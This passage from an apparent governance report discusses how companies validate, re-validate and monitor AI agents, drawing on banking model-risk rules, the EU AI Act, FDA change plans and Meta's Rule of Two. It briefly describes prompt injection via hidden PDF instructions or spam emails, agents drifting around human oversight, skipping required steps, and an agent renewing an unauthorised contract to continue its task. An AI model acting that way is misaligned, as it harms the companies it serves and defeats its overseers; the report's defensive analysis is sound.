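| Human oversight | Approval at checkpoints; audits of the approvers | Oversight processes that the organisation defines and documents | Mostly the organisation's choice; guidance suggests reviewers who can override the system |
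| Numerical thresholds | None | None | None |

Singapore's framework is the most useful of the three for someone designing an agent, because it covers tools, permissions and approvals. The NIST framework works better as a checklist for a whole AI programme. ISO/IEC 42001 adds an outside check that the company does what it has written down. A company could sensibly use all three, since they rarely conflict.

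### What a certificate leaves out

If the manufacturer gains its ISO certificate in March and launches the invoice agent in April, the auditor will have certified the company without seeing the agent. Even if the agent had been running in March, the auditor would have looked at the test plan, the records and perhaps a few sample cases, without running thousands of invoices to estimate the error rate. The certificate shows that the company has a working process for managing AI, but an agent produced by that process could still be unsafe.

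A good process makes a safe agent more likely. A company that has no list of its agents and no one responsible for them will probably test them badly, and preparing for certification forces it to fix such problems. But customers and managers may mistake the certificate for a test result. Certification by itself also doesn't show that a high-risk system complies with the EU AI Act, whose duties apply to the individual system.

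### Are missing thresholds a flaw?

Two manufacturers with identical invoice agents could both plausibly claim to follow all three texts while testing and monitoring very differently. One tests its agent on 30 invoices, reviews its records every three months and will stop the agent only after losing €100,000. The other tests on 30,000 invoices, checks payments every night and pauses the agent after a handful of errors. Both test before launch, monitor afterwards and have written criteria for stopping, but the first knows only that its agent probably fails on fewer than one invoice in ten.

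Defenders of flexible guidance reasonably argue that no single threshold suits every agent. An error rate of 1% is excellent for an agent that suggests meeting times but far too high for one that pays invoices. Thresholds would also go out of date as models improve, and developers might tune their agents to pass a known test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute accordingly advises evaluators to match the amount of testing and the thresholds to the system. For simpler applications such as chatbots, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* similarly offers guidance on which scores are good enough and how much testing different contexts require.

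This reply justifies not setting one threshold for everyone, but it doesn't justify letting a company launch an agent without setting any of its own. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to set thresholds in advance, though it doesn't prescribe the values, and voluntary frameworks could include the same provision for every agent that can do serious damage.

A company can often derive its thresholds from the loss it will accept. Suppose a wrong payment costs the manufacturer €400 on average and it will tolerate losses of €2,000 a week. That allows five wrong payments among 10,000 invoices, or 0.05%. The team needs about 6,000 error-free test invoices to support this rate under the 3/n rule, or three days of shadow running at full volume.

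The manufacturer can use the same figure to decide when to pause the agent. An agent that gets 0.05% of payments wrong makes one wrong payment a day on average. If the errors are independent, it will make five or more in a day only about once a year. The manufacturer could therefore check each day's payments at night and pause the agent if five or more are wrong, with few false alarms. Detecting a slower rise in errors would also require a weekly count.

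A framework could require this calculation without fixing any of the inputs. Companies might still choose a generous tolerance so that their agents pass, which is a good reason to have someone outside the product team approve the figure before the test results come in.

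## What can be learned from the rules banks follow for their models?

Banks use formulas, which they call models, for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default or valuing bonds. An error in a model can cost a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. Banks have long employed people outside the product team to question the team's figures. Model risk management is their term for limiting the harm from wrong or misused models.

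*Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, set the standard form of this practice. The US Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026, the agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes AI agents. Most of SR 11-7's ideas still suit the invoice agent, and one of them conflicts with the proposal to monitor only the most important agents.

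### Monitoring as part of validation

Suppose a model predicts that 3% of a bank's 10,000 borrowers, or about 300, will default within a year. If 420 default, the model is probably wrong or the economy has changed, and the bank should adjust the model or stop relying on it.

Bankers call this comparison of predictions with results *outcomes analysis*. It is one of three parts of validation in both SR 11-7 and its successor. Another is checking the model's *conceptual soundness*, or whether its design, assumptions and data make sense for the job. The third is *ongoing monitoring*, which checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change, so testing a model before launch is only part of validating it.

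The proposal would have a company validate every agent before launch and then track only a few. US supervisors suggest nearly the reverse for minor models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank can limit its work on an immaterial model to listing it, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. This approach makes sense for a formula, since a monthly count takes little work and a full validation takes specialists weeks. An agent also needs tests before launch, because a single run can leak a confidential memo. But if banks are expected to monitor even their least important models, a company should hesitate to leave its less important agents unmonitored.

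Both texts also require "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. These people need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation that others act on their findings. At the manufacturer, the challenger could be a senior accountant who doesn't report to the head of the agent project and has the authority to delay the launch.

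### What replaced SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the new guidance, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. Under the guidance, banks should generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need forces them to use it sooner, they should explain its limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

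The agencies write that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank merely for not complying with it. They can still act against a bank whose poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning, so it applies to a program that scores payments for fraud but not to an agent that reads the score and blocks the payment. The invoice agent would probably fall outside the guidance even without the footnote, because its output is a payment and the agencies define a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates.

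The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a July paper by the consultancy CRA, still described this request as planned.

Despite the exclusion, banks must still manage agents under supervisors' general expectations for risk management, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also expects other risk management practices to cover these systems.

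On 4 November, the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. OCC (2026) uses the new federal term "super intelligence" for AI and aims the framework mainly at generative and agentic systems. Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure grow. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

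Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, lists what examiners may look for. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document what an agent is for, what it must not do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. After launch, monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC phrases most of it as what a bank "may" or "could" do, but banks will still read it closely because it indicates what examiners are likely to ask.

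State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Supervisors outside the United States have mostly kept newer AI within their rules. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023, before companies used many agents. The regulator considers the statement relevant to AI used in modelling, though it isn't about agents. *Agent Risk Management*, a blog post on delegating work to agents, lists the statement's five principles: identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and "mitigants", such as restricting a model that performs poorly.

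Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), went further by changing the definition of a model. Its old guideline covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. The new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results", according to DWW's summary of the changes. An invoice agent at a Toronto bank would therefore probably count as a model, while the same agent at a New York bank would not. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI had proposed a twelve-month transition, but institutions asked for three years and got about a year and a half.

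The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) wrote guidelines for AI as a whole, so it didn't have to decide whether an AI agent is a model. It announced the proposal on 13 November 2025, in a statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The final version applies to all financial institutions and all AI technologies (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026), and lets institutions match their efforts to their risks. MAS also supervises brokers and fund managers, so the guidelines cover AI agents in the securities industry too.

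According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over the life cycle of each AI system take effect in October 2028. This order is sensible because an institution has to know which AI it uses and who is responsible for it before it can control each system properly. But it also means institutions can use agents for two years before the most detailed controls apply.

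MAS considers the matter still open for agents. It began developing safeguards for them with the industry in July (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). In 2027, it plans to ask institutions what further guidance on agents they would find useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*).

| Text | Covers | Starts | AI agents | Before deployment | After deployment |
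|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance (SR 26-2) | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | April 2026 | Excluded | Validation, with exceptions for urgent needs | Monitoring and outcomes analysis |
| OCC examiner framework | Banks the OCC supervises | November 2026 | Included | Documented purpose and limits; risk classification | Monitoring of average results and rare serious failures |
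| UK SS1/23 | Banks that use approved models to calculate their capital | May 2024 | Not mentioned specifically | Classification and independent validation | Continued validation; mitigants for poor performance |
| Canada's E-23 | Banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies | May 2027 | Probably included | Review in proportion to risk | Monitoring in proportion to risk |
| MAS guidelines | All financial institutions in Singapore | October 2027 and October 2028 | Included | Risk assessment and life cycle controls | Life cycle controls continue |

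All five texts are supervisory guidance and lack the force of a statute like the EU AI Act. They carry more weight than IMDA's or NIST's frameworks because a supervisor inspects banks and can ask to see the evidence. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who said that banking regulators are stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

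### Ranking and listing the invoice agent

US banks rank models by materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the business depends on a model's output. Banks can often measure it in money, for example by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is how important the model's use is to the bank. Banks then consider inherent risk, which rises with a model's complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and problems with its data.

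If the average invoice is for €1,500, the invoice agent pays out €3 million a day. A bank's rules would require full validation and monitoring of this agent because its exposure is high, its purpose is to settle the company's debts, and it depends on a complex model that nobody at the company built.

The US guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A bank's ranking would therefore probably place the in-house legal assistant that leaked a personnel memo low, because it handles no money, and could underrate an agent that unfairly rejects job applicants. The EU AI Act, by contrast, does not address a company's own financial losses. The OCC's newer framework is a better guide for ranking agents because it also considers data sensitivity, the scope of an agent's permissions and whether its actions can be reversed.

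Under the US guidance, banks should also assess risk across all their models together. If the manufacturer's invoice, recruitment and supplier-records agents all run on the same language model, one bad update to that model could damage all three at once. A company that ranks its agents one at a time will miss this shared risk.

An inventory makes such shared dependencies visible. Banks commonly keep one that covers models in development as well as those in use. For the invoice agent, an entry might look like this:

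| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Match invoices to orders and pay them |
| Forbidden actions | Changing bank details; approving new suppliers |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Underlying model | Developer, version and date of the last known change |
| Materiality | High (€3 million a day) |
| Evidence | 6,000 shadow-run invoices without an error |
| Known weaknesses | Blurred scans; forged invoices that match a real order |
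| Next full review | In six months, or sooner after a significant change |

The hardest part is deciding when to review a model again. SR 11-7 asked banks to review each model at least once a year, and in 2025 the OCC clarified that this didn't require small community banks to repeat the validation annually. The 2026 guidance sets no interval and bases the timing on the model's purpose and method, and on how often and how much it changes.

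### Where the rules fit agents badly

A bank can check a credit model by comparing the number it produces for each borrower with whether that borrower eventually repays or defaults. An agent's run has no single result to compare with a later outcome, because it produces a decision, a chain of tool calls and perhaps an email.

The manufacturer can avoid much of this by breaking the run into questions it can answer, such as whether the agent paid the right supplier the right amount, only once, and into the right account. It can answer some of these within a day from the nightly comparison with the bank statement. But a forged invoice that matches a real order may be discovered only when the real supplier asks for its money, perhaps six weeks later, so the company should treat recent fraud figures as provisional.

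Complaints are a misleading measure too. Suppliers will call if the agent wrongly refuses to pay them, but may keep quiet if it pays them twice. Banks have a similar problem with loans, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. The manufacturer can solve this more easily by having clerks check a random sample of all the agent's decisions.

Outcomes analysis can't detect a skipped step when the agent still pays correctly, so rules that check the agent's trace have to catch these cases.

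General-purpose assistants are even harder to validate. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots. A bank traditionally validates a model for a stated use, but employees can use an assistant in hundreds of ways that nobody listed. The OCC's framework partly solves this by classifying each use case separately, but this works only if the bank can stop employees from inventing risky new ones.

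Suppliers also hide how their models work. The US guidance recommends that banks understand a vendor model's design and development data, but acknowledges that they may never receive the code, data or method. Banks have for decades used credit scores whose exact formulas they can't see, and they check those scores against actual defaults. A company can check a language model in the same way. But a bank can keep using one version of a credit score for years, while the developer of a language model may change it without changing its name. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions in Singapore are responsible for AI that others developed or operate, so a supplier's secrecy doesn't excuse them.

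The most serious mismatch is that agents can change many times between yearly reviews. Suppose the accounting department edits the invoice agent's instructions every two weeks and the developer updates the model every three months. A yearly review would then cover about 30 changes. By then, the average change would have been live for six months, and the agent would have processed 260,000 invoices with it. Reviews on fixed dates are therefore useful mainly for catching slow changes, and the company also needs tests that run whenever the instructions or the model change.

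### Why the principles still carry over

Several banking experts think the existing tools are good enough to start with. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to check that banks' AI operates safely. Before SR 11-7 was replaced, the trade group CBA (2025) wrote that it remained an effective foundation even as banks adopted AI, though CBA also wanted the text clarified to reduce barriers to adoption. Banks had already paid for systems built around SR 11-7, so CBA's members had an interest in keeping most of it.

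The agencies' decision to exclude agents may not be evidence against this view. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that they excluded agents because the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework. The OCC's November framework supports this explanation. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some principles of model risk management may be instructive for agents if banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to systems that change often and don't always give the same answer.

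The practices that carry over best to AI agents are listing them, naming an owner for each, putting the most effort into those that could do the most harm, and having an outsider challenge the results. A company can do all of this whatever technology it uses. The definition of a model, which is based on numerical estimates, and the yearly schedule carry over worst. Nobody has shown how much even the practices that carry over best reduce losses. The agencies base their guidance on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and cite no study comparing banks with strong and weak controls.

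A manufacturer has no validation department, so it can fairly object to the cost of following these rules. US supervisors direct the guidance mainly at very large banks. But they also write that good validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the company is organised, so one capable person may be enough for a handful of agents. It is hard to find someone who is both expert and independent. The engineer who understands the agent probably helped to build it, and the internal auditor may never have read a trace. Hiring an outside tester for a few weeks before launch would solve this more cheaply than creating a department.

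According to *Agent Risk Management*, a supervisor wants to know four things: what standard the company set, how it tested the system against that standard, whether the system met the thresholds, and whether an informed outsider would find the approach reasonable. A manufacturer that tested its invoice agent on only 30 invoices could answer the first three questions satisfactorily, but an informed outsider would consider the test far too small.

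## When does a changed agent need to be validated again?

The manufacturer's 6,000 error-free invoices are evidence about the version of the agent that processed them. The agent changes about 30 times a year, so repeating the full validation after every change is impractical. But if the company never repeats it, it relies on evidence about a system it no longer runs.

### What can change

Any part of an agent or its surroundings can change after approval. The company makes some of these changes, hears about others from suppliers, and may miss the rest.

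| What changes | Example for the invoice agent | How the company finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A new sentence about credit notes | It makes the change |
| Permissions and approval limits | Clerks now approve payments above €10,000 instead of €500 | It makes the change |
| Tools | A new version of the PDF reader | It makes the change or the tool's supplier announces it |
| Model | The developer replaces the model | The developer usually announces it, but may update a model without renaming it |
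| Memory | The agent stores notes on suppliers' habits | It may not notice, because the agent writes the notes |
| Data | Suppliers redesign their invoices | It may not notice |
| Users | Another department starts sending in expense claims | It may not notice |
| Other agents | The supplier-records agent gets new instructions | It may not notice, especially if another team or company runs that agent |

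A company can most easily control the changes it makes itself, by blocking each release until the agent passes its tests. It can also make some of the hidden changes visible by staying on a fixed version of a model, which some developers allow, and by saving dated copies of the agent's memory.

The proposal to track only the most important agents after launch leaves a gap, because untracked agents change too. Even a small edit can matter, as it did for Artefact's fictional sales agent. The company can deal with changes it makes or hears about by rerunning the agent's old tests each time, without continuous monitoring. For the in-house legal assistant, that could mean just repeating the test of its access rights.

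### The EU test for a substantial modification

The EU AI Act has a legal test for when a changed high-risk system needs a new assessment. The test will apply to the recruitment agent, but not to the invoice agent. Under Article 3(23), in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, a change after release is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and the change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

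Correcting a spelling mistake in the recruitment agent's emails would not qualify, even if the correction was unplanned. Adding a tool that searches applicants' social media probably would, because the new data could introduce biases that the original tests did not cover. Using the agent to choose employees for promotion would change its purpose. The definition refers to compliance being "affected", not reduced, so an unplanned switch to a new model might qualify even if the new model ranks applicants better.

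After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it. A customer that makes the modification itself becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Before editing the agent's instructions or connecting a new tool, a company that buys a recruitment agent should therefore check whether the change is a substantial modification. It can consult the instructions for use, which the Act requires to list any changes the provider determined in advance.

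Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Most company agents run on a rented model that does not learn from their work, and it is unclear whether an agent that only saves notes to its memory "continues to learn". Providers of agents that this rule does not cover can still plan for changes, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw.

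The Act is less clear about how specific the plan has to be. A provider could write that it will "update the model from time to time" and claim that this covers almost any change. The exemption covers predetermined changes to a system's performance as well as to the system itself, so a cautious provider would state what performance it expects after an update and how it will check this. But providers of recruitment systems assess their own systems, so an outsider may not read a vague plan until an authority investigates.

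### Can an agent drift out of compliance?

Nannini and colleagues argue that this test works badly for agents whose behaviour shifts without anyone changing them. They distinguish three cases.

*Anticipated adaptation* includes choosing tools from a documented list, using information from earlier in the same session, and looking up documents. None of this is a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.

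*Continued learning* means retraining the agent's model on data from real use. If the provider did not foresee and test this, any resulting change in behaviour may require a new assessment.

*Emergent drift* is the hardest case. An agent may combine its tools in unexpected ways, build up memories that alter its behaviour, or find ways around human oversight. Suppose a recruiter rejects several applicants who live far away, and the recruitment agent notes that she prefers local candidates. As hundreds of such notes accumulate, the agent starts to rank distant applicants lower, even though nobody edited it and no single note made much difference.

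According to this argument, a provider that can't detect such drift can't know whether the agent still behaves as it did when the provider assessed it. The provider therefore can't show that the agent meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging, human oversight and monitoring. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot be placed on the EU market, and they call this the current legal position.

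They wrote in April 2026, when they expected enforcement to begin in August. Lawmakers have since postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, so this is not the current position. The argument still matters for companies designing agents to sell or use after that date.

The underlying problem comes from EU product law, on which the AI Act builds. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on that law, treats updated software as a new product if three conditions hold: the update changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate; it creates a different hazard or a higher risk; and somebody supplies the modified product or puts it into service. This test suits a software patch, which has a version number and a release date, better than a change like the recruitment agent's preference for local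 applicants, which has neither. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

They find it unclear whether a product has been supplied again when it changes in the hands of the same customer, but Article 43(4) largely settles this for high-risk AI by requiring a new assessment even if the current deployer just keeps using the system. The harder question is when a gradual shift becomes "a change". An authority could compare today's agent with the one the provider originally assessed and treat the whole difference as the change, so the exact date wouldn't matter. This seems the most sensible reading, though the definition doesn't spell it out. It also wouldn't cover cases where the system itself hasn't changed. If applicants start writing their CVs differently, for example, the agent may become less accurate, and the provider's separate duties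 to keep the system accurate and correct it when it no longer complies would apply instead.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The conclusion is true almost by definition for an agent whose provider keeps no usable records, because the Act requires logs and monitoring. But it is too strong if "untraceable" includes any drift too small to detect. Every statistical check misses small shifts, and even a doubling of the invoice agent's error rate could go unnoticed for months. A conventional credit-scoring formula has the same weakness when borrowers' circumstances change, and the Act regulates such systems without banning them. A provider could reasonably argue that it complies if it would detect drift large enough to cross the thresholds it set in advance.

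The remedies Nannini and colleagues propose also suggest that many agents could comply. They want providers to save versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and have a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. The provider of the recruitment agent would need these saved versions to tell drift from ordinary variation. It could run the same 500 applications with January's memory and with June's, keeping everything else the same. If the rankings differ much more than they do between two runs with January's memory, the notes have changed how the agent ranks applications.

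An even simpler remedy is to limit what can drift: the provider could clear the agent's memory after each vacancy and give it a fixed list of tools. Limiting memory also helps with data protection. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority wants agents' memory to be separated by user and purpose, kept for a limited time and erasable.

The argument is stronger for systems of several agents. Nannini and colleagues write that published methods can't yet determine whether such a system still complies once its behaviour drifts. They cite the simulations in *Agent Drift* as evidence that drift can at least be measured. A provider that lets several recruitment agents share a growing memory and choose their own tools would therefore struggle to prove much about their compliance by December 2027. Building a more limited system would be wiser than hoping for better methods.

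### Planning for change in Singapore and at the FDA

In version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, IMDA added advice on handling change, because small modifications to a complex system can have much larger effects. It suggests that companies define what triggers a review. Triggers can be technical (a new model or a modified tool), environmental (a new business context), related to performance (unusual or worse behaviour) or regulatory (new legal requirements). The depth of the review depends on the risk. Minor changes, such as refined instructions, may get a light review. Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full one. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

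The list of triggers is useful, particularly because it includes changes that nobody at the company made. The categories are less reliable. IMDA gives a refined instruction as an example of a minor change, but one careless sentence in an instruction could lead the invoice agent to skip its search for duplicates. The company should run at least a short set of tests after every edit and let the results determine how deep the review goes.

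The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter method for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but under a *predetermined change control plan*, it can get permission for certain future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the plan's three parts: a list of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It replaced a 2024 version that described the same parts.

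The 2024 version recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These may include retraining a model on new data of the same kind or supporting another make of scanner. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan itself. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need new permission, and the FDA can seize devices changed in breach of the plan.

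| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework | FDA change plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | Companies' AI agents | Medical devices that use AI |
| Changes planned in advance | Not substantial modifications | No separate treatment | Allowed without new permission if they pass the agreed tests |
| Who approves the plan | The provider itself, for recruitment systems | The company | The FDA |
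| What leads to a full reassessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | A material or critical change | A significant change outside the plan, or a failure to follow it |
| Pass marks for a change | Not specified | Not specified | Set by the manufacturer in advance and reviewed by the FDA |

A company that rents a language model can't fully copy the FDA's method. A device manufacturer that retrains its own model knows the data and the training method, but the invoice agent's owner may know only the new model's name and price, which isn't enough to describe the change specifically. The company can still choose the tests and pass marks before the new model arrives, and have someone outside the product team approve them.

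The FDA also recommends comparing a modified device with both the original and the most recent version, which is a good defence against gradual drift. Suppose the manufacturer accepts any edit that raises the invoice agent's referrals to clerks by no more than half a percentage point over the previous version. After 26 edits in a year, referrals could rise from 4% to 17% without any edit failing the test. A comparison with the original version would reveal the increase long before that.

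### A new model for the invoice agent

Suppose the developer announces that it will retire the invoice agent's model in 60 days and offers a successor. The 6,000 clean invoices are weak evidence of the new model's accuracy, so the manufacturer needs new evidence. The agent's purpose, permissions and thresholds are the same, and so is the ordinary code that checks totals, so the team only has to confirm that nobody changed these during the switch.

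The team first runs the new model in a sandbox on its difficult test cases: forged and duplicate invoices, wrong currencies, reworded instructions, a bank connection that breaks just after a payment, and 200 PDFs with hidden instructions. The team keeps the agent's own instructions unchanged so that any difference in the results comes from the model. If the new model needs new instructions, the team tests the two as one release.

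Then the new version runs in shadow for three days. The current version pays 6,000 invoices while the new one records what it would have done with each. A program compares the decisions, and clerks examine only the disagreements. Checking 60 disagreements at ten minutes each would take ten hours. When the versions agree on a payment, the nightly check of the bank statement covers both decisions. A forged invoice that matches a real order could get past both versions and the nightly check, so the sandbox tests include forgeries.

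The results might look like this:

| Measure | Original version | Current version | New model | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments in 6,000 invoices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invoices referred to clerks | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Payments requested without a search for duplicates | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hidden instructions obeyed in 200 PDFs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The manufacturer would approve the new model based on wrong payments alone, but the referral rate is slightly too high and would give clerks 24 more invoices a day than the original version did. The extra referrals would take up clerks' time but lose no money, so the team could improve the instructions and test again, or ask the outside reviewer to accept a higher limit.

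The three missing searches are much more serious. A rule already blocks any payment without a search for duplicates, but it covers only that step. A model that skips one required step may skip others for which nobody wrote a rule, and the earlier tests of the agent's procedure no longer show how it behaves. The agent should therefore go through full validation again, in which the team reopens the risk assessment, writes new test cases, examines whole traces and has an outsider challenge the results.

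The manufacturer should write down such consequences before it sees any results:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The agent meets every limit | Release it in stages, starting with small invoices |
| It exceeds only the referral limit | Adjust it and test on new invoices, or have the outside reviewer approve a new limit |
| It makes one wrong payment | Find the cause, then test on 6,000 new invoices; a second wrong payment means full validation |
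| It makes two or more wrong payments, skips a required step, obeys a hidden instruction or attempts a forbidden action | Full validation |

An agent that makes one wrong payment gets a second test because even a very good agent will often make one. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, five times better than the manufacturer's limit of 0.05%, still has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 6,000 invoices, but only a 12% chance of making two or more. If the team changes nothing between the two tests, the second test barely raises a bad agent's chance of passing. An agent exactly at the limit would pass about 6% of the time instead of 5%.

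If the retirement date arrives before the new version passes, the manufacturer should reduce the agent's powers, for example by letting it pay only invoices under €500 while clerks release the rest. It should do the same if the weekly rerun of old invoices reveals that the developer has changed the model without warning, because an untested version is then already making payments. The old version may no longer be available for comparison, so the manufacturer should save the invoices and the agent's decisions on them after every validation so that it can still run the tests.

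## Which agents warrant continuous oversight?

Comparing versions of an agent, reading samples of traces and checking the bank statement every night all take staff time. The manufacturer can justify this for an agent that pays out €3 million a day, but hardly for one that summarises meetings. It therefore has to choose which agents to oversee continuously, with programs that check their work every day and a named person who responds to alerts the same day.

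### The case for selecting

Suppose the manufacturer has 200 agents. The invoice agent raises 22 alerts a day, about two of which correctly flag a wrong payment, and each of the other agents raises one. Checking all 221 alerts at ten minutes each would take 37 hours a day, and a single clerk can check only about 40. If she takes them in random order, she will reach about four of the invoice agent's alerts and catch a wrong payment roughly every three days. If she starts with the invoice agent, she will catch nearly two a day and still have time for 18 other alerts.

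Oversight can also cost more than the errors it finds. If a clerk who costs €40 an hour spends one hour a week checking the meeting summariser, that comes to about €2,000 a year, which could easily be more than its mistakes cost.

Many companies already choose which agent actions people review. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit group, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 53% said their organisations let agents run alone on low-risk tasks but have people review riskier actions. Only 13% reported fully autonomous agents.

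Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK give stricter advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under this advice, the manufacturer would not use an agent for invoices. That would remove much of the need for continuous oversight, but also much of the benefit of agents, and clerks handling the invoices would also make some wrong payments. The advice is more convincing for single actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, than for whole jobs.

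### What to rank agents by

Every common basis for ranking finds some dangerous agents and puts others too low.

| Basis | Ranks high | Ranks too low |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use | The recruitment agent | The invoice agent, because few special rules cover payments to suppliers |
| Severity of the worst action | The agent that edits suppliers' bank details | An agent that makes thousands of small mistakes |
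| Irreversibility | Agents that send money or email | An agent whose mistakes are reversible but go unnoticed |
| Autonomy | Agents that need no approval | A recruitment agent whose scores the recruiter always follows |
| Access to sensitive data | The in-house legal assistant | An agent that can stop a production line |
| Exposure to untrusted input | The invoice agent, which reads strangers' PDFs | The legal assistant, which reads only internal documents |
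| Scale | The invoice agent, with 2,000 runs a day | The agent that edits bank details a few times a day |

A company can usually tell from an agent's permissions how much damage the agent could do, but it can only guess how often a rare failure will happen. It should therefore rank agents first by the damage they could do.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious outcome an agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. Even if clerks must approve all payments above €10,000, the invoice agent could send 100 payments of €9,900 to the same forger before the nightly check, a total of €990,000. A daily limit for each supplier would reduce this maximum much more than a lower approval limit would.

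Some outcomes are serious regardless of the amount of money involved. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent tries to renew an expiring subscription to document-signing software so that it can continue its task. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody authorised.

### The rule of 2

Some combinations of properties are dangerous enough to rule out before any ranking. The main concern is hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Nobody has a reliable defence against it, so Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) aims to limit what a successful attack can achieve. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

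- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta calls for human approval of the agent's actions or "another reliable means of validation". Its example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no access to private messages, or needs approval to send anything to a stranger.

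Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applies the rule to agents that process personal data. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) describes an email agent with all three properties and concludes that companies should not allow it. An agent that reads untrusted input and sensitive data may not take any automatic action without human supervision. An agent that reads untrusted input and acts by itself may not have access to sensitive or personal data. An agent that handles sensitive data and acts by itself needs guarantees that the information is secure and intact. Changing the agent's own long-term memory also counts as an action.

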